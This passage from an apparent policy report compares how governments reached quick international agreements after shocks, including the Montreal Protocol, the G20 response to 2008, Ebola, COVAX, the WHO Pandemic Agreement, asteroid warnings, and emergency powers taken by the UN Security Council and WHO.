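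Two years is fast for a treaty that changed a worldwide industry, but most of the preparation was done before then. The United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) had already brought governments together and helped them conclude a framework convention shortly before the ozone hole was reported. The convention committed them to little beyond research and cooperation. Its main value was in giving them regular meetings and a treaty to which they could add stricter rules.

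DuPont, a leading producer of CFCs, expected to profit from the substitutes it was developing, and it switched from opposing regulation to supporting it. This removed a treaty's strongest opponent in the United States. The Reagan administration usually disliked regulation, but Secretary of State George Shultz found the scientific evidence convincing and helped persuade it to support a treaty. Mostafa Tolba, the head of UNEP, then brokered compromises among the other governments.

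The Montreal Protocol's threat of trade restrictions gave reluctant countries a reason to join, and its terms gave developing countries more time to make their cuts. These provisions helped the protocol cover most of the world's consumption of ozone-depleting chemicals from the start, and eventually every country joined.

The Montreal Protocol at first required industrial countries only to halve their consumption of the main CFCs by about the end of the century. In 1990 the members agreed to end that consumption by 2000 and created a fund to help poorer countries switch to substitutes. In 1992 they brought the deadline forward to 1996. The world has now phased out about 98 percent of ozone-destroying substances compared with 1990 levels.

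The members could speed up because of an unusual rule in the protocol. A large majority can tighten the limits on chemicals the protocol already covers, and the decision binds all members after six months without further ratification. Governments had agreed in 1987 to let a majority impose deeper cuts on them later, when they knew more about the danger and the cost of substitutes. Of the four cases, this is the best example of governments deliberately making an agreement easy to strengthen quickly.

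The ozone agreement worked partly because every tonne of CFCs that a country did not release helped, so even a weak first agreement was useful. Members also had years to correct it, and cheap substitutes for CFCs appeared during that time. A government that had to give up a decisive weapon would have no comparable substitute.

### What the quick agreements had in common

| Case | Trigger | Time from trigger to agreement | Breadth | Depth | What existed beforehand |
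|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan | Atomic bombings, August 1945 | No agreement; talks suspended after four years | Ten of twelve commission members, but not the Soviet Union | Very deep, if adopted | A detailed plan, but no established body |
| Hotline | Cuban missile crisis, October 1962 | 8 months | The two superpowers | Shallow | Ordinary diplomatic contacts |
| Limited Test Ban Treaty | Cuban missile crisis, October 1962 | 9 months | Three nuclear powers, without France or China | Moderate; underground tests continued | Eight years of talks and a rejected offer from 1961 |
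| Chernobyl conventions | Reactor explosion, April 1986 | 5 months | Open to all, with the Soviet Union taking part | Shallow | The IAEA, its experts and its guidelines |
| Montreal Protocol | Report of the ozone hole, 1985 | 2 years | 82 percent of consumption at first, later every country | Moderate at first, then deep | A framework convention, UNEP and emerging substitutes |

The times in the table depend heavily on which event is treated as the trigger. The test ban treaty took eight years from the first formal talks, and the Montreal Protocol took thirteen from Molina and Rowland's 1974 paper. Measuring only from the shock to the signature underestimates how long such an agreement takes to prepare.

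The political scientist John Kingdon developed a theory that fits this pattern. He studied how issues reach the top of the agenda in Washington and distinguished three conditions that usually develop separately. A problem has to become hard to ignore, experts need a workable solution, and the political mood has to favour action. When all three coincide, there is a *policy window*, a short period in which a large change is possible. People whom Kingdon calls policy entrepreneurs then try to connect their preferred solution to the problem before the window closes.

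In the ozone case, scientists had identified the problem, UNEP and the chemical industry had much of a solution, and the American government had come to favour action. Tolba and Shultz acted as policy entrepreneurs. In 1963 Khrushchev became willing to accept a solution that had been available for almost two years. In 1946 everyone recognised the problem and the Americans had an elaborate solution, but political conditions were unfavourable in both Washington and Moscow.

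Kingdon's theory is harder to apply to several countries at once, because the policy window has to be open in every country whose consent is essential. If the politics were favourable half the time in each of five countries, independently of the others, they would be favourable in all five only about 3 percent of the time. A shared shock can improve these odds considerably by changing the mood in every country at once. It can also push governments apart if each blames another or sees a chance to gain an advantage.

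The theory also applies to bad proposals. A frightened government may adopt whatever plan is ready, and in the late 1940s some people had plans for preventive war. If nobody has prepared a careful international response before a crisis, officials who have spent years drafting an emergency law or a military operation will have an advantage.

Together First's *How to save the world*, which draws lessons from earlier attempts to reform global governance, supports preparing early but warns that sweeping reforms with no route to political adoption will "stay on the shelf". The Baruch Plan shows that even official backing from the most powerful country may not be enough to get a reform adopted.

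### Five conditions for a successful warning shot

Five conditions could plausibly explain why some warning shots lead to international agreements and others do not: an established international body, a clear cause, harm that crosses borders, compatible political interests and a ready-to-use solution. Chernobyl met all five, but the other cases fit the pattern less clearly.

An established body was very useful in 1986 and 1987, but unnecessary in 1963, when three governments could negotiate directly. It was also insufficient after Three Mile Island and Fukushima, when the IAEA already existed. The importance of such a body probably depends on how many countries have to agree. Two or three governments that can remove a threat themselves don't need a new secretariat, but fifty countries with only months to act almost certainly need an existing one.

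Knowing what caused a disaster seems to help governments reach agreement less than one might expect. Everybody knew what had destroyed Hiroshima, and investigators could trace the accidents at Three Mile Island and Fukushima to particular reactors, but none of these events produced a treaty. The Montreal Protocol succeeded even though governments signed it before scientists had conclusive evidence that CFCs were causing the Antarctic ozone hole. A strong theory and an alarming observation were enough because the first cuts were affordable. Governments would probably want firmer evidence before accepting something as demanding as the Baruch Plan.

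Agreement seems to depend on whether leaders believe their own country could suffer next time. Fallout on their territory is a powerful way to convince them, and harm across borders is a good explanation for the different responses to Three Mile Island and Chernobyl. A near miss can also convince them. The missile crisis caused no nuclear explosion, but it preceded two agreements.

Compatible interests were present in every success and absent in 1946, which makes this condition look decisive, but it is also the easiest to fit to the facts afterwards. A historian can always conclude that two governments that signed a treaty must have had compatible interests. The condition is useful only when observers can check it before the outcome. Stalin's crash programme was a bad sign for the Baruch Plan from the beginning, and DuPont's work on substitutes was a good sign for an ozone agreement, so an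 observer who knew about both could have made a reasonable prediction in advance.

A ready solution also preceded every success, but the Baruch Plan shows that having one isn't enough, even when experts have worked out the details. The kind of solution may matter more. The test ban avoided inspection, the Chernobyl conventions avoided safety standards, and the Montreal Protocol began with partial cuts, so governments could agree without first settling the question that divided them most. An emergency plan could use the same approach if the difficult part can wait. But if stopping the catastrophe depends on inspecting a rival's most secret laboratory, a quick agreement that leaves out inspection would not protect anyone.

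These comparisons can't establish which conditions are necessary. Five conditions that can each be present or absent make 32 possible combinations, and the accidents and crises here cover only a few. The conditions also came from studying several of these cases, so their fit is unsurprising. A proper test would apply them to events that nobody used to draw up the list.

### The cases that history remembers

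People tend to study the shocks that led to treaties, because a treaty leaves a date, a text and an institution with an interest in celebrating its origins. Events that led only to a few meetings are easier to forget. Suppose 50 frightening events occurred and five led to treaties. If historians remember those five and only five of the others, such events will seem to produce a treaty half the time, although the real rate is one in ten.

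Studying only the successes can also make a helpful condition look like a reliable one. Suppose an international body already existed in 40 of the 50 events, including all five that led to treaties. Someone who studied only those five might conclude that founding such a body reliably leads to a treaty, even though 35 of the 40 events with a body produced no treaty. Failures such as Three Mile Island and Fukushima help correct this error, but two well-known cases are not a representative sample of all the failures.

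A list of shocks also leaves out the treaties on Antarctica and outer space, which governments concluded before any major disaster occurred in either place. These cases suggest that restraining an activity may be easier before anyone depends on it, and that governments that wait for a shock can miss the years when agreement would have been easiest.

The missile crisis counts as a warning shot because the two leaders stopped in time. If they had not, there might have been no hotline or test ban, and few historians might have survived to study the crisis. A record that contains only the near misses people survived makes learning from near misses look safer than it is.

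## Financial crisis, epidemics and standby arrangements

Governments sometimes start cooperating urgently only after the harm has begun, as they did in the financial crisis of 2008, the West African Ebola epidemic of 2014 and the COVID-19 pandemic. None of these threatened human survival, but each required dozens of governments to act together within weeks or months, and each led to proposals for acting faster next time.

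### The G20 after Lehman Brothers

The American investment bank Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy on 15 September 2008, and banks around the world became afraid to lend to one another. The leaders of the Group of Twenty (G20), which includes most of the largest rich and developing economies, held their first summit in Washington 60 days later. They met again in London on 2 April 2009, 199 days after the bankruptcy, and announced $1.1 trillion to support lending and trade. Their finance ministers had been meeting as the G20 since 1999, so governments did not have to negotiate over whom to invite.

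*International Coordination of Economic Policies in the Global Financial Crisis* (Truman, 2019) dates the outbreak of the crisis to 9 August 2007, when the French bank BNP Paribas stopped investors from withdrawing money from three funds because it could no longer value their American mortgage assets. The London summit came almost twenty months later, so measuring the response from Lehman's collapse makes it look faster than it was.

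Truman blames the delay on officials' failure to agree that there was a crisis. In September 2007, regulators assured central bank governors that the American market in risky mortgages was too small to bring down major banks. The Federal Reserve, the American central bank, had earlier simulated a 20 percent fall in house prices without finding very severe damage. The simulation left out how housing losses would weaken banks and how weakened banks would then harm the rest of the economy.

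Some officials may also have softened their warnings for fear of provoking a crisis, though Truman can't tell how worried they were. The fear would have been reasonable, because a frank warning about a bank can start a run on it. Unlike a warning about an asteroid, a warning that one country is close to a decisive weapon could also increase the danger, by making its rivals speed up their own programmes.

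The most important emergency measure, the Federal Reserve's *swap lines*, didn't need a summit. Foreign banks had borrowed heavily in dollars, which their own central banks could not print. Through a swap line, a foreign central bank exchanged its own currency for dollars, lent the dollars to its banks, and later reversed the exchange. The Federal Reserve opened the first two in 2007, for the euro area and Switzerland, and had fourteen by the end of October 2008. Helleiner (2021), in *Legacies of 2008*, treats them as the first, often neglected, example of closer cooperation in the crisis. In an interview published by Good Authority, *The G20 didn't help much during the financial crisis* (2015), he points out that all of them were in place before the G20 leaders first met.

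Drezner argues that the system of global economic governance worked, and he views international institutions much more favourably than Helleiner does. But according to Boston Review, both consider the Federal Reserve's swap lines crucial. The Federal Reserve could act quickly because it already had the legal authority, the dollars and the contacts. It also decided which countries received a line, and the others had no right to one. Helleiner doubts that anyone can count on the same political conditions in a future crisis.

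### What was new in the London pledges

The $1.1 trillion consisted of four pledges. The largest went to the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to countries in financial trouble.

| Pledge | Headline amount | What it contained |
|---|---|---|
| Loans to the IMF | $500 billion | About $200 billion already offered by Japan and the European Union; the rest still to find |
| Special Drawing Rights | $250 billion | New reserves for all IMF members |
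| Trade finance | $250 billion | $3–4 billion of new money; the rest was a target for how much trade to support |
| Development bank lending | $100 billion | More lending, some of it brought forward from later years |

In *Numbers mask lack of specifics*, a *Financial Times* analysis written at the time, Giles estimated the genuinely new commitments at less than $100 billion and thought most of those would have happened without the summit. *G20's trillion dollar magic tricks* (2009), from the campaigning site Amandla, was almost as harsh but put new or guaranteed money far higher, at a little under half of the total. The two must be counting different things, because Giles's figure can only be so low if it leaves out the Special Drawing Rights, which the IMF creates and members can exchange for dollars, euros, yen or sterling. They were new, but the IMF distributes them by voting share, so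 the seven largest advanced economies received 44 percent.

The IMF's governors approved the Special Drawing Rights on 7 August 2009, about four months after the summit (IMF, 2009). The loans took longer. The Congressional Research Service's *The Global Financial Crisis* (2009) counted $255 billion in pledges by June, but the Bretton Woods Project's *The potential development implications of enhancing the IMF's resources* (2009) found that at the beginning of July only Japan had formally signed, for the $100 billion it had promised before the summit.

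The G20 wanted most of the loans to end up in a permanent set of credit lines called the New Arrangements to Borrow. The enlarged version took effect on 11 March 2011, almost two years after the London summit, once enough members had finished their domestic procedures. By then members had pledged more than $300 billion in separate loans to cover the gap (IMF, 2011). An emergency agreement could likewise start with whatever each government can provide at once and replace it later with something permanent.

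After another round of borrowing in 2012, the IMF's lending capacity reached about $1 trillion by May 2014, four times its earlier level, according to Brau and Stedman. The promise that critics had mocked was largely kept, but mostly after the worst of the crisis, which Truman thinks governments had contained by mid-2009. Unlike a pledge of vaccines, which doesn't slow a virus before the vaccines arrive, the announcement may have helped before the money arrived, because investors are less likely to flee a country if they expect the IMF to rescue it.

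The G20 also claimed a combined stimulus of $5 trillion by the end of 2010. That figure included the extra borrowing that happens in any recession, when tax revenue falls and more people claim unemployment benefits. Carnegie Endowment's *G20 could shed more light less heat* (2010) cites an IMF estimate that deliberate crisis spending would come to only $2 trillion. Brookings' *The April 2009 London G-20 Summit in Retrospect* (2010) calls the distinction a false debate, because both kinds of borrowing leave people with more money.

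That is a good argument about what ended the recession, but it doesn't show what cooperation added. Unemployment benefits would have risen without a summit, so they aren't evidence of the agreement's depth. Even the $2 trillion probably overstates that depth, since China announced its large stimulus just before the Washington summit and the United States passed its own in February 2009, before the London summit.

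Agreement on spending lasted less than fifteen months. At the Toronto summit in June 2010, Germany, Britain, China and Canada wanted governments to cut their deficits more aggressively, while the United States wanted those that could afford it to wait. The Carnegie Endowment thinks the leaders exaggerated the split, because most members were still applying some stimulus and the advanced economies planned to reduce their deficits at similar speeds. Other commitments survived. According to OECD's *Toronto, Canada 2010*, the members extended to the end of 2013 their promise not to raise new trade barriers.

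The rescue also left much resentment. In March 2008 the Federal Reserve had used a power it had not used since the Depression to help another bank buy the failing investment bank Bear Stearns. In 2010 Congress narrowed that power so that it could no longer be used to save a single firm. This is a *rollback*, the opposite of Higgs's ratchet, in which lawmakers withdraw or restrict powers after a crisis. A rollback protects the public from abuse but can also remove a tool that worked, and Truman worries that measures like this will make the next joint response harder.

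### The Ebola mission of 2014

Ebola began spreading in Guinea in December 2013 and reached Liberia and Sierra Leone. Health officials identified it in March 2014. The World Health Organization (WHO) did not declare an international emergency until 8 August, when the disease had killed almost 1,000 people. If cases in an epidemic double every four weeks, waiting twelve weeks means facing eight times as many.

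On 18 September the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 2177, which called the epidemic a threat to international peace and security, the first time the Council had described a disease outbreak this way. About 130 countries co-sponsored the resolution, a record at the time. It urged governments to send doctors, equipment and money, and to lift travel restrictions that were isolating the three countries, but it set no penalties for refusing. Its main effect was to make a health problem the concern of presidents and prime ministers.

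The next day the UN General Assembly backed a proposal by the Secretary-General, Ban Ki-moon, for a UN Mission for Ebola Emergency Response (UNMEER), the first UN mission set up to fight a disease. Staff began arriving at its headquarters in Ghana within about ten days. This was unusually fast for the UN, which often needs months to deploy peacekeepers, but it came six months after officials identified the outbreak.

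The mission coordinated UN agencies, moved supplies, provided vehicles and aircraft, and helped pay local workers, but it did not treat patients. It aimed to have 70 percent of patients isolated and 70 percent of burials conducted safely by 1 December. Safe burials mattered because mourners were catching the disease from bodies. Guinea and Liberia largely met both targets, but parts of Sierra Leone did not. The mission closed on 31 July 2015. The epidemic killed more than 11,000 people in all.

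It is hard to say how much of the improvement UNMEER caused. New cases in Liberia started to fall while the mission was still arriving, partly because people had changed how they cared for the sick and buried the dead. Foreign governments also sent their own help, including American and British soldiers. Some American treatment centres opened so late that they had hardly any patients.

An independent panel led by Barbara Stocking, a former head of the charity Oxfam GB, reviewed WHO's response in 2015. It credited UNMEER with attracting political attention and money, but criticised it for bypassing aid agencies' existing coordination system. The panel advised against creating similar missions in future health emergencies and preferred to strengthen WHO. Even when a new body is announced quickly, it can lose weeks working out who does what.

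### Vaccines and COVAX

COVID-19 produced one of the fastest technical responses in history. Chinese scientists published the new coronavirus's genetic sequence in early January 2020. Volunteers received the first trial vaccine in March, and Britain authorised a vaccine on 2 December, less than eleven months after the sequence appeared. The fastest vaccine development before that, for mumps, took about four years. Scientists had already worked on related viruses, and governments paid companies to build production lines before anyone knew whether the vaccines would work.

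Sharing the vaccines was much slower. In 2020, WHO and two organisations that specialise in developing and buying vaccines created COVAX to buy doses for rich and poor countries together. Its first shipment reached Ghana on 24 February 2021, eleven weeks after Britain's first vaccination. COVAX aimed to deliver 2 billion doses by the end of 2021 but delivered fewer than a billion. It had delivered almost 2 billion by the time it closed at the end of 2023.

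Rich governments signed their own contracts with manufacturers while COVAX was still raising money, and many ordered several times as many doses as they needed. Countries could join COVAX and still buy elsewhere, so membership barely restrained the richest buyers. COVAX also depended heavily on one Indian manufacturer, and India halted most exports in spring 2021 when its own epidemic became catastrophic.

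Sharing a vaccine fairly, unlike inventing one, requires many governments to give up doses their own voters want. COVAX asked them to do this in the middle of the emergency, when it was politically hardest.

### The Pandemic Agreement and its missing annex

Charles Michel, then president of the European Council, proposed a pandemic treaty in November 2020. WHO's members agreed to start negotiating one in December 2021 and missed their first deadline, in May 2024. The World Health Assembly, in which all WHO members have a vote, adopted the Pandemic Agreement, which WHO describes as legally binding, on 20 May 2025. This was four and a half years after Michel's proposal, whereas two conventions were finished within five months of the Chernobyl explosion.

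Even then, the agreement could not take effect because members had postponed the hardest part, an annex on Pathogen Access and Benefit-Sharing. Under this system, countries would quickly share samples and genetic data from dangerous pathogens, and manufacturers would share the resulting vaccines, drugs and tests. DCNews' *Tratatul pandemiilor rămâne blocat. OMS extinde negocierile pentru vaccinuri* reports that participating manufacturers would give WHO access to 20 percent of their production during a pandemic, donating at least half of that and selling the rest at affordable prices.

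The dispute is mainly about when companies must commit themselves. Many poorer countries want researchers and companies to register and sign contracts before they can use the data. According to KBIA's *There's a global pandemic treaty that's signed -- and in 'limbo.'* (2026), wealthy countries accept the 20 percent but object that contracts at that stage would slow science when speed matters most. A researcher studying how a virus enters human cells, for example, needs to combine viral data with data on human proteins, and restrictions on either would hinder the work.

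James Love, who directs the campaign group Knowledge Ecology International, proposes leaving the data open and requiring a contract only when a company wants to sell a product made from it. Sangeeta Shashikant, a legal adviser to the campaign group Third World Network, replies that by then a company could refuse to sign. This is the problem of shifting power that Fearon identified. A country that discovers a pathogen has bargaining power until it publishes the sequence, and afterwards it has to rely on promises.

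The two sides have come closer on how the system would work. *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement* (Buder, 2026) compares the models that the African countries and the European Union each presented in July 2026. Both include a network of laboratories coordinated by WHO, recognised databases, legally binding contracts, and a permanent identifier that links each sample to the data from it. In the African model, the country that finds a pathogen keeps control of the samples and raw data, and users accept obligations early. The European model connects existing laboratories and databases under common rules, with different kinds of access for different users.

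The Assembly originally wanted the annex by May 2026, but when that deadline arrived, it gave the negotiators up to another year. South Africa's representative told the Assembly that "a hollow annex is worse than no annex", as The Straits Times' *WHO states strike deal to extend talks on pandemic treaty* (2026) reports.

The ninth round of talks ended on 13 November 2026, again without a finished text. WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) gives May 2027 as the new target. The negotiators reported significant progress on access and benefits, and Boursorama's *Des "progrès" en vue de finaliser l'accord de l'OMS sur les pandémies* (2026) says they will meet three more times between January and March. Countries can sign and ratify the agreement only after the Assembly adopts the annex, and 60 must ratify it before it enters into force. In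 May 2026 Helen Clark, a former New Zealand prime minister and co-chair of an independent review of the COVID-19 response, thought this could take another two to three years.

The negotiators know that another pandemic could start at any time, but they don't know when. *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan 2026, Third World Network) reports that delegations at the September round saw no reason to rush, given what was at stake. Taking their time may well serve their national interests, and Fearon's model predicts this kind of delay when an agreement is meant to last.

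The United States, which announced its withdrawal from WHO in January 2025, is not taking part and is instead offering individual countries health aid in return for pathogen data. Suerie Moon, a global health researcher in Geneva, told NPR that these deals could undermine the shared system. A government that can get aid for its data now has less reason to wait for WHO, and each government that accepts weakens the bargaining position of the others.

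### Alarms and meetings arranged in advance

WHO's members have had more success changing existing rules. On 1 June 2024 the Assembly amended the International Health Regulations, which set out how countries report and respond to outbreaks, and the changes took effect for most countries in September 2025. Amendments to the regulations bind every member that doesn't reject them within a set period, whereas an ordinary treaty binds only the governments that actively join it. The United States rejected the 2024 amendments.

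The amendments add a higher level of alarm called a *pandemic emergency*. WHO's director-general can declare one when a disease is spreading widely, or is likely to, and threatens to overwhelm health systems and seriously disrupt societies. Each country must also name an authority to coordinate how it carries out the regulations. A new financial mechanism is meant to help poorer countries find money but has no large fund of its own. Declaring a pandemic emergency doesn't let WHO close borders or order lockdowns, and its recommendations to governments are still not binding.

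The regulations cover only health. In 2021 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, proposed an Emergency Platform for "complex global shocks", meaning crises that affect several countries and several parts of life at once. He wanted standing authority to call together governments, UN agencies, banks, companies and others as soon as a shock was serious enough, under procedures they had already agreed. Each activation would have lasted for a limited time, and the platform would not have been a new organisation.

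The case for such a general arrangement is that nobody knows which disaster will come next. In *Hazards with Escalation Potential*, Stauffer, Kirsch-Wood and colleagues (2023) drew on an expert survey and other evidence to pick out, from a UN list of 302 hazards, ten that could grow into a global catastrophe. These ten tend to spread quickly from one system to another and overwhelm the usual emergency services. Existing institutions mostly prepare for familiar, manageable disasters. A flood agency and a health ministry can each do their jobs well and still have no plan for a disaster that shuts down power, food supplies and hospitals at once.

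Some governments feared that the platform would give the Secretary-General too much discretion or intrude on their sovereignty. In the Pact for the Future, adopted in September 2024, UN members agreed that the UN should respond better to complex global shocks. But the Pact asks the Secretary-General only to consider ways of doing this within his existing authority and in consultation with member states. It gives him no new power to start a response by himself. He can still telephone leaders and invite them to a meeting, but they have not promised to come.

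### Asteroid 2024 YR4

Governments have gone further with asteroids, where two international groups set thresholds for responding before they had an asteroid to apply them to. The International Asteroid Warning Network combines observations from astronomers around the world and issues a warning if an object more than about 10 metres across has at least a 1 percent chance of hitting Earth. The Space Mission Planning Advisory Group, which consists mainly of space agencies, starts considering missions if the object is larger than about 50 metres and could hit within 50 years.

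A telescope in Chile discovered asteroid 2024 YR4 on 27 December 2024. It was between 40 and 90 metres across, big enough to destroy a city but not to threaten humanity. By late January its chance of hitting Earth in December 2032 had passed 1 percent, and the network issued a warning on 29 January 2025, 33 days after the discovery. The space agencies discussed it within days and decided to keep watching before recommending a mission. The estimated chance reached about 3 percent on 18 February, then fell sharply as new observations arrived, and by 24 February the danger was practically gone.

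The warning system worked as its designers intended. Nobody had to argue about whether a 1 percent chance of impact justified a meeting, and astronomers published the rising estimate even though they expected it to fall. However, the episode ended before governments faced a harder decision. The asteroid was about to disappear from view until 2028, so if the chance had stayed at 3 percent, they might have had to start building a spacecraft without knowing whether they needed it.

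They would also have had to decide who would pay for a deflection mission and who would launch it. A failed deflection could move the point of impact from one country to another. For a large asteroid with little warning, the best tool might be a nuclear explosion, which the 1963 test ban forbids in space. The two groups can only advise on these questions.

Rhodes and Kemp found few disputes over fairness in asteroid defence, perhaps because nobody owns asteroids and watching for them costs governments little. They saw a danger in relying on a few partners, especially NASA, because one withdrawal could do serious damage. They also found much less planning for what to do on the ground if a deflection failed.

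### What states will settle beforehand

Governments readily agree on contact points, because naming an official takes almost no effort and leaves every later decision open. They also accept triggers, but mostly ones that lead to a warning or a meeting. The 1 percent rule is uncontroversial partly because it obliges nobody to launch anything. When a trigger depends on one official's judgement, as the Emergency Platform's would have, governments worry about who that official will be. WHO's declaration of a flu pandemic in 2009 had already led to bitter arguments of this kind.

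Rhodes and Kemp suggest exploring *tail risk treaties*, which would rapidly step up action when early signs of a catastrophe appear. A government might accept a drastic measure more easily while the danger is remote and it doesn't know whether it will have to make sacrifices. But early agreement is only easier if the future losers are hard to identify. In the pathogen talks, everyone knows which countries have the large drug companies and which expect to be short of vaccines, so negotiating early has not ended the dispute.

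Money is easier to arrange in advance than one might expect, at least for financial crises. When the IMF activated its enlarged credit lines in 2011, they totalled about $581 billion from 39 members or member institutions, including China, Russia and the United States. Most of the lenders had already obtained approval at home. Activation still required the consent of lenders with 85 percent of the voting credit, so the largest kept a good deal of control. The lenders also expected repayment, whereas a government that gives away vaccines or shuts down a laboratory can't recover the cost.

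What each government refuses depends heavily on what it controls. European countries with large drug industries resist compulsory contracts that would apply from the earliest stages of research. African governments won't promise to share pathogen data without a guarantee of what they will receive in return. The United States has rejected the new health regulations altogether, although it was the largest contributor to the credit lines of the IMF, where it has the most influence. An emergency plan for an existential threat would need the kind of commitments these governments refuse, because states are often least willing to promise their most valuable contributions in advance.

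## International bodies that took emergency powers

Governments promise little before a crisis, but during one they have sometimes let international bodies do things that no treaty clearly allowed. The UN Security Council took new powers after the attacks of 11 September 2001, WHO during the 2003 SARS epidemic, and European institutions from 2010, when several eurozone countries struggled to pay their debts. These cases are the closest available evidence of how a stronger world authority might behave in an emergency.

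### Sudden leaps in authority

*International authority and the emergency problematique* (Kreuder-Sonnen, 2019) calls this kind of change an *authority leap*. Political scientists had mostly explained the unplanned growth of international bodies as *mission creep*, in which officials gradually take on work that governments never gave them. They may exploit vague wording in their mandate, or define problems so that solving them always requires more of their services. Governments may not notice for years. An authority leap happens quickly and in public, and the most powerful members usually support it.

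During a leap, a body starts making decisions that its founders left to others, such as writing laws when its job was to enforce them. It also overrides rights that normally protect the states or people it governs. Its leaders defend both steps as necessary to deal with an exceptional threat. This defence is hard to answer while people are frightened, because anyone who objects seems to be playing down the danger.

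International bodies have no police, so they need their members to comply. Kreuder-Sonnen therefore argues that a body can take emergency powers only with at least the silent consent of its most powerful members, and that weaker members will bear most of the burden. Most international bodies have no written rules for emergencies. Their leaders tend to act informally and deny that they are using exceptional powers, so no rule sets when those powers should end.

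### Why some powers last

After a leap in authority, an international body may keep its new powers (a ratchet) or have them cut back (a rollback). Kreuder-Sonnen gives several reasons to expect ratchets. The powerful states that benefited can usually block a repeal, and many organisations can change their rules only by unanimity or a large majority. International law is also unusually easy to change through practice. If enough states tolerate a breach, lawyers may come to accept it as a new reading of the rules.

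In *International Organizations’ Emergency Powers*, an E-International Relations summary of his book on the subject, Kreuder-Sonnen argues that whether emergency powers are kept or limited depends on which side makes the more convincing case about their proportionality. Supporters argue that the danger makes the measures necessary and that they work. Opponents argue that they are useless or unnecessary, or that they restrict rights too much. Power alone can't explain the outcome, because powerful states have sometimes wanted to keep a measure and still had to accept limits on it.

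Which arguments people find credible depends on the circumstances. A ratchet is likely if the crisis still seems serious, the measures appear to have worked, and they mostly restrict governments. A rollback is more likely once the fear has faded, or if the measures take away rights that nearly everyone thinks individuals should have.

### Law for every country in 17 days

The Security Council adopted Resolution 1373 on 28 September 2001, 17 days after the September 11 attacks and without a public debate. It required every country to make supporting terrorists a crime, freeze suspects' money, tighten border controls and share intelligence. Many of these duties came from a 1999 treaty on the financing of terrorism. Only a minority of countries had joined that treaty, but the resolution made much of it binding on the rest.

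The Council had often issued binding orders, but only about particular conflicts in particular places. Resolution 1373 covered terrorism in general, applied to all countries and had no end date. Some international lawyers concluded that the Council had exceeded its powers under the UN Charter. The Council's permanent members maintained that the Charter allowed the resolution. Andrés Franco, the deputy ambassador of Colombia, which had a seat on the Council at the time, later explained why nobody resisted: "Who would dare to say anything in that moment?"

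The United States wrote most of the resolution, with some British help, and modelled it on its own counterterrorism law, so it had to change almost nothing at home. China and Russia also found it easy to comply. Smaller Western democracies had to tighten their security laws at the expense of constitutional rights, and some governments in developing countries used the resolution to justify suppressing their opponents.

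The Council legislated again in 2004 with Resolution 1540, on keeping weapons of mass destruction from terrorists. This time Brazil, India, Pakistan and many other countries objected. They argued that the Charter gave the Council no right to make general laws, and that one body should not both write and enforce the rules. Supporters replied that such weapons in terrorists' hands were the greatest danger to mankind, and dismissed the objections as "legal niceties". The Council changed some wording and adopted the resolution. When it legislated on foreign terrorist fighters in 2014, almost no one outside universities protested.

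Kreuder-Sonnen regards this as a clear ratchet. *Emergency Politics After Globalization* (Heupel, Koenig-Archibugi and colleagues, 2021), a collection of short essays, gives reasons for a more cautious reading. Heupel counts only three subjects on which the Council has legislated, and concludes that states accept the power only in limited circumstances. The Council could use it again if its permanent members agreed on a threat.

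She also finds that the Council won acceptance partly by demanding little. Its committee on Resolution 1540 asks for reports like those governments already send to other UN bodies, and puts countries that need help in touch with organisations that can provide it. It did not punish governments that went years without reporting. The Council therefore passed the timing and breadth tests easily, but probably gave up some depth. Leniency may be tolerable when most countries already want to stop terrorists from getting weapons. It would be much riskier if one careless or defiant laboratory could cause the catastrophe.

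### The sanctions lists and the Kadi judgment

After the attacks, the Council also added many more people to its list of those suspected of links to al-Qaida or the Taliban. Every country had to freeze these people's assets and stop them from travelling. The Council gave them no hearing and no court to appeal to. A Canadian federal court compared their situation to *The Trial*, Franz Kafka's novel about a man who cannot find out what he has done wrong.

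The Security Council listed Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, in October 2001. The European Union froze his assets, and he challenged the freeze in the EU's courts. In September 2008 the Court of Justice struck it down because Kadi had been unable to answer the accusations or get an effective review. The ruling meant that EU governments could not lawfully carry out the Council's orders in this way, though the court did not claim any authority over the Council itself.

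In December 2009 the Council created an ombudsperson, an independent official who examines requests to be removed from the list. At first the ombudsperson could only report to the Council's sanctions committee. Since 2011, a recommendation to remove someone has taken effect after 60 days unless every committee member votes to keep the person listed or one of them refers the case to the full Council. The committee removed Kadi in October 2012, eleven years after he was listed.

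The United States and most other permanent members of the Security Council had wanted to keep both the legislative powers and the original sanctions system. According to E-International Relations, the sanctions differed from the legislative powers because they took basic rights from named individuals, and the argument over them peaked between 2006 and 2012, when fear of terrorism had declined. Campaign groups, sympathetic governments and lawyers joined the opposition to the sanctions.

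Persuasion may be only part of the explanation. The Court of Justice also had practical leverage, because if banks across the EU no longer had to freeze the money, the sanctions would have had a large gap. The countries that opposed Resolution 1540 also had good legal arguments, but they had no court that could stop the resolution from being applied in a major economy.

The rollback was also incomplete and slow. The ombudsperson is not a court, depends on governments for secret evidence and deals only with this list, which now covers al-Qaida and Islamic State. A listed person was unable to use their own money for eleven years.

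### WHO and SARS

Before 2003, WHO relied heavily on governments to tell it about epidemics. The International Health Regulations covered only a few diseases, including cholera, plague and yellow fever, and governments could keep WHO from publishing information about outbreaks on their territory. Members had been discussing broader rules since the mid-1990s but had made little progress.

SARS, a dangerous new form of pneumonia, emerged in China in November 2002. The Chinese authorities denied the problem at first, but WHO learned of it from other sources and issued a global alert in March 2003. In April it advised travellers to postpone inessential trips to Hong Kong and the Chinese province of Guangdong. It later extended the advice to other places, including in Canada, for a total of ten areas. WHO had no mandate to issue these warnings. A *Washington Post* article compared it to the unelected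 leader of a lifeboat, who "gave orders that no one wanted to be the first to disobey". WHO also broke with its usual practice by publicly criticising China.

SARS infected 8,096 people and killed 774 before health workers stopped its spread within months. Most governments considered WHO's response a success. *WHO decides on the exception?* (Hanrieder and Kreuder-Sonnen, 2014) describes how that response became the model for the revised health regulations, which WHO's members adopted in 2005. The regulations now cover any disease or event that threatens international health, and WHO can use unofficial reports. The director-general decides whether to declare an international emergency, after consulting a committee he or she picks from a roster of experts.

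This made the expansion of WHO's powers hard to reverse, but the members approved it by a formal procedure after seeing how WHO had used the powers. The Security Council, by contrast, simply repeated what it had done before.

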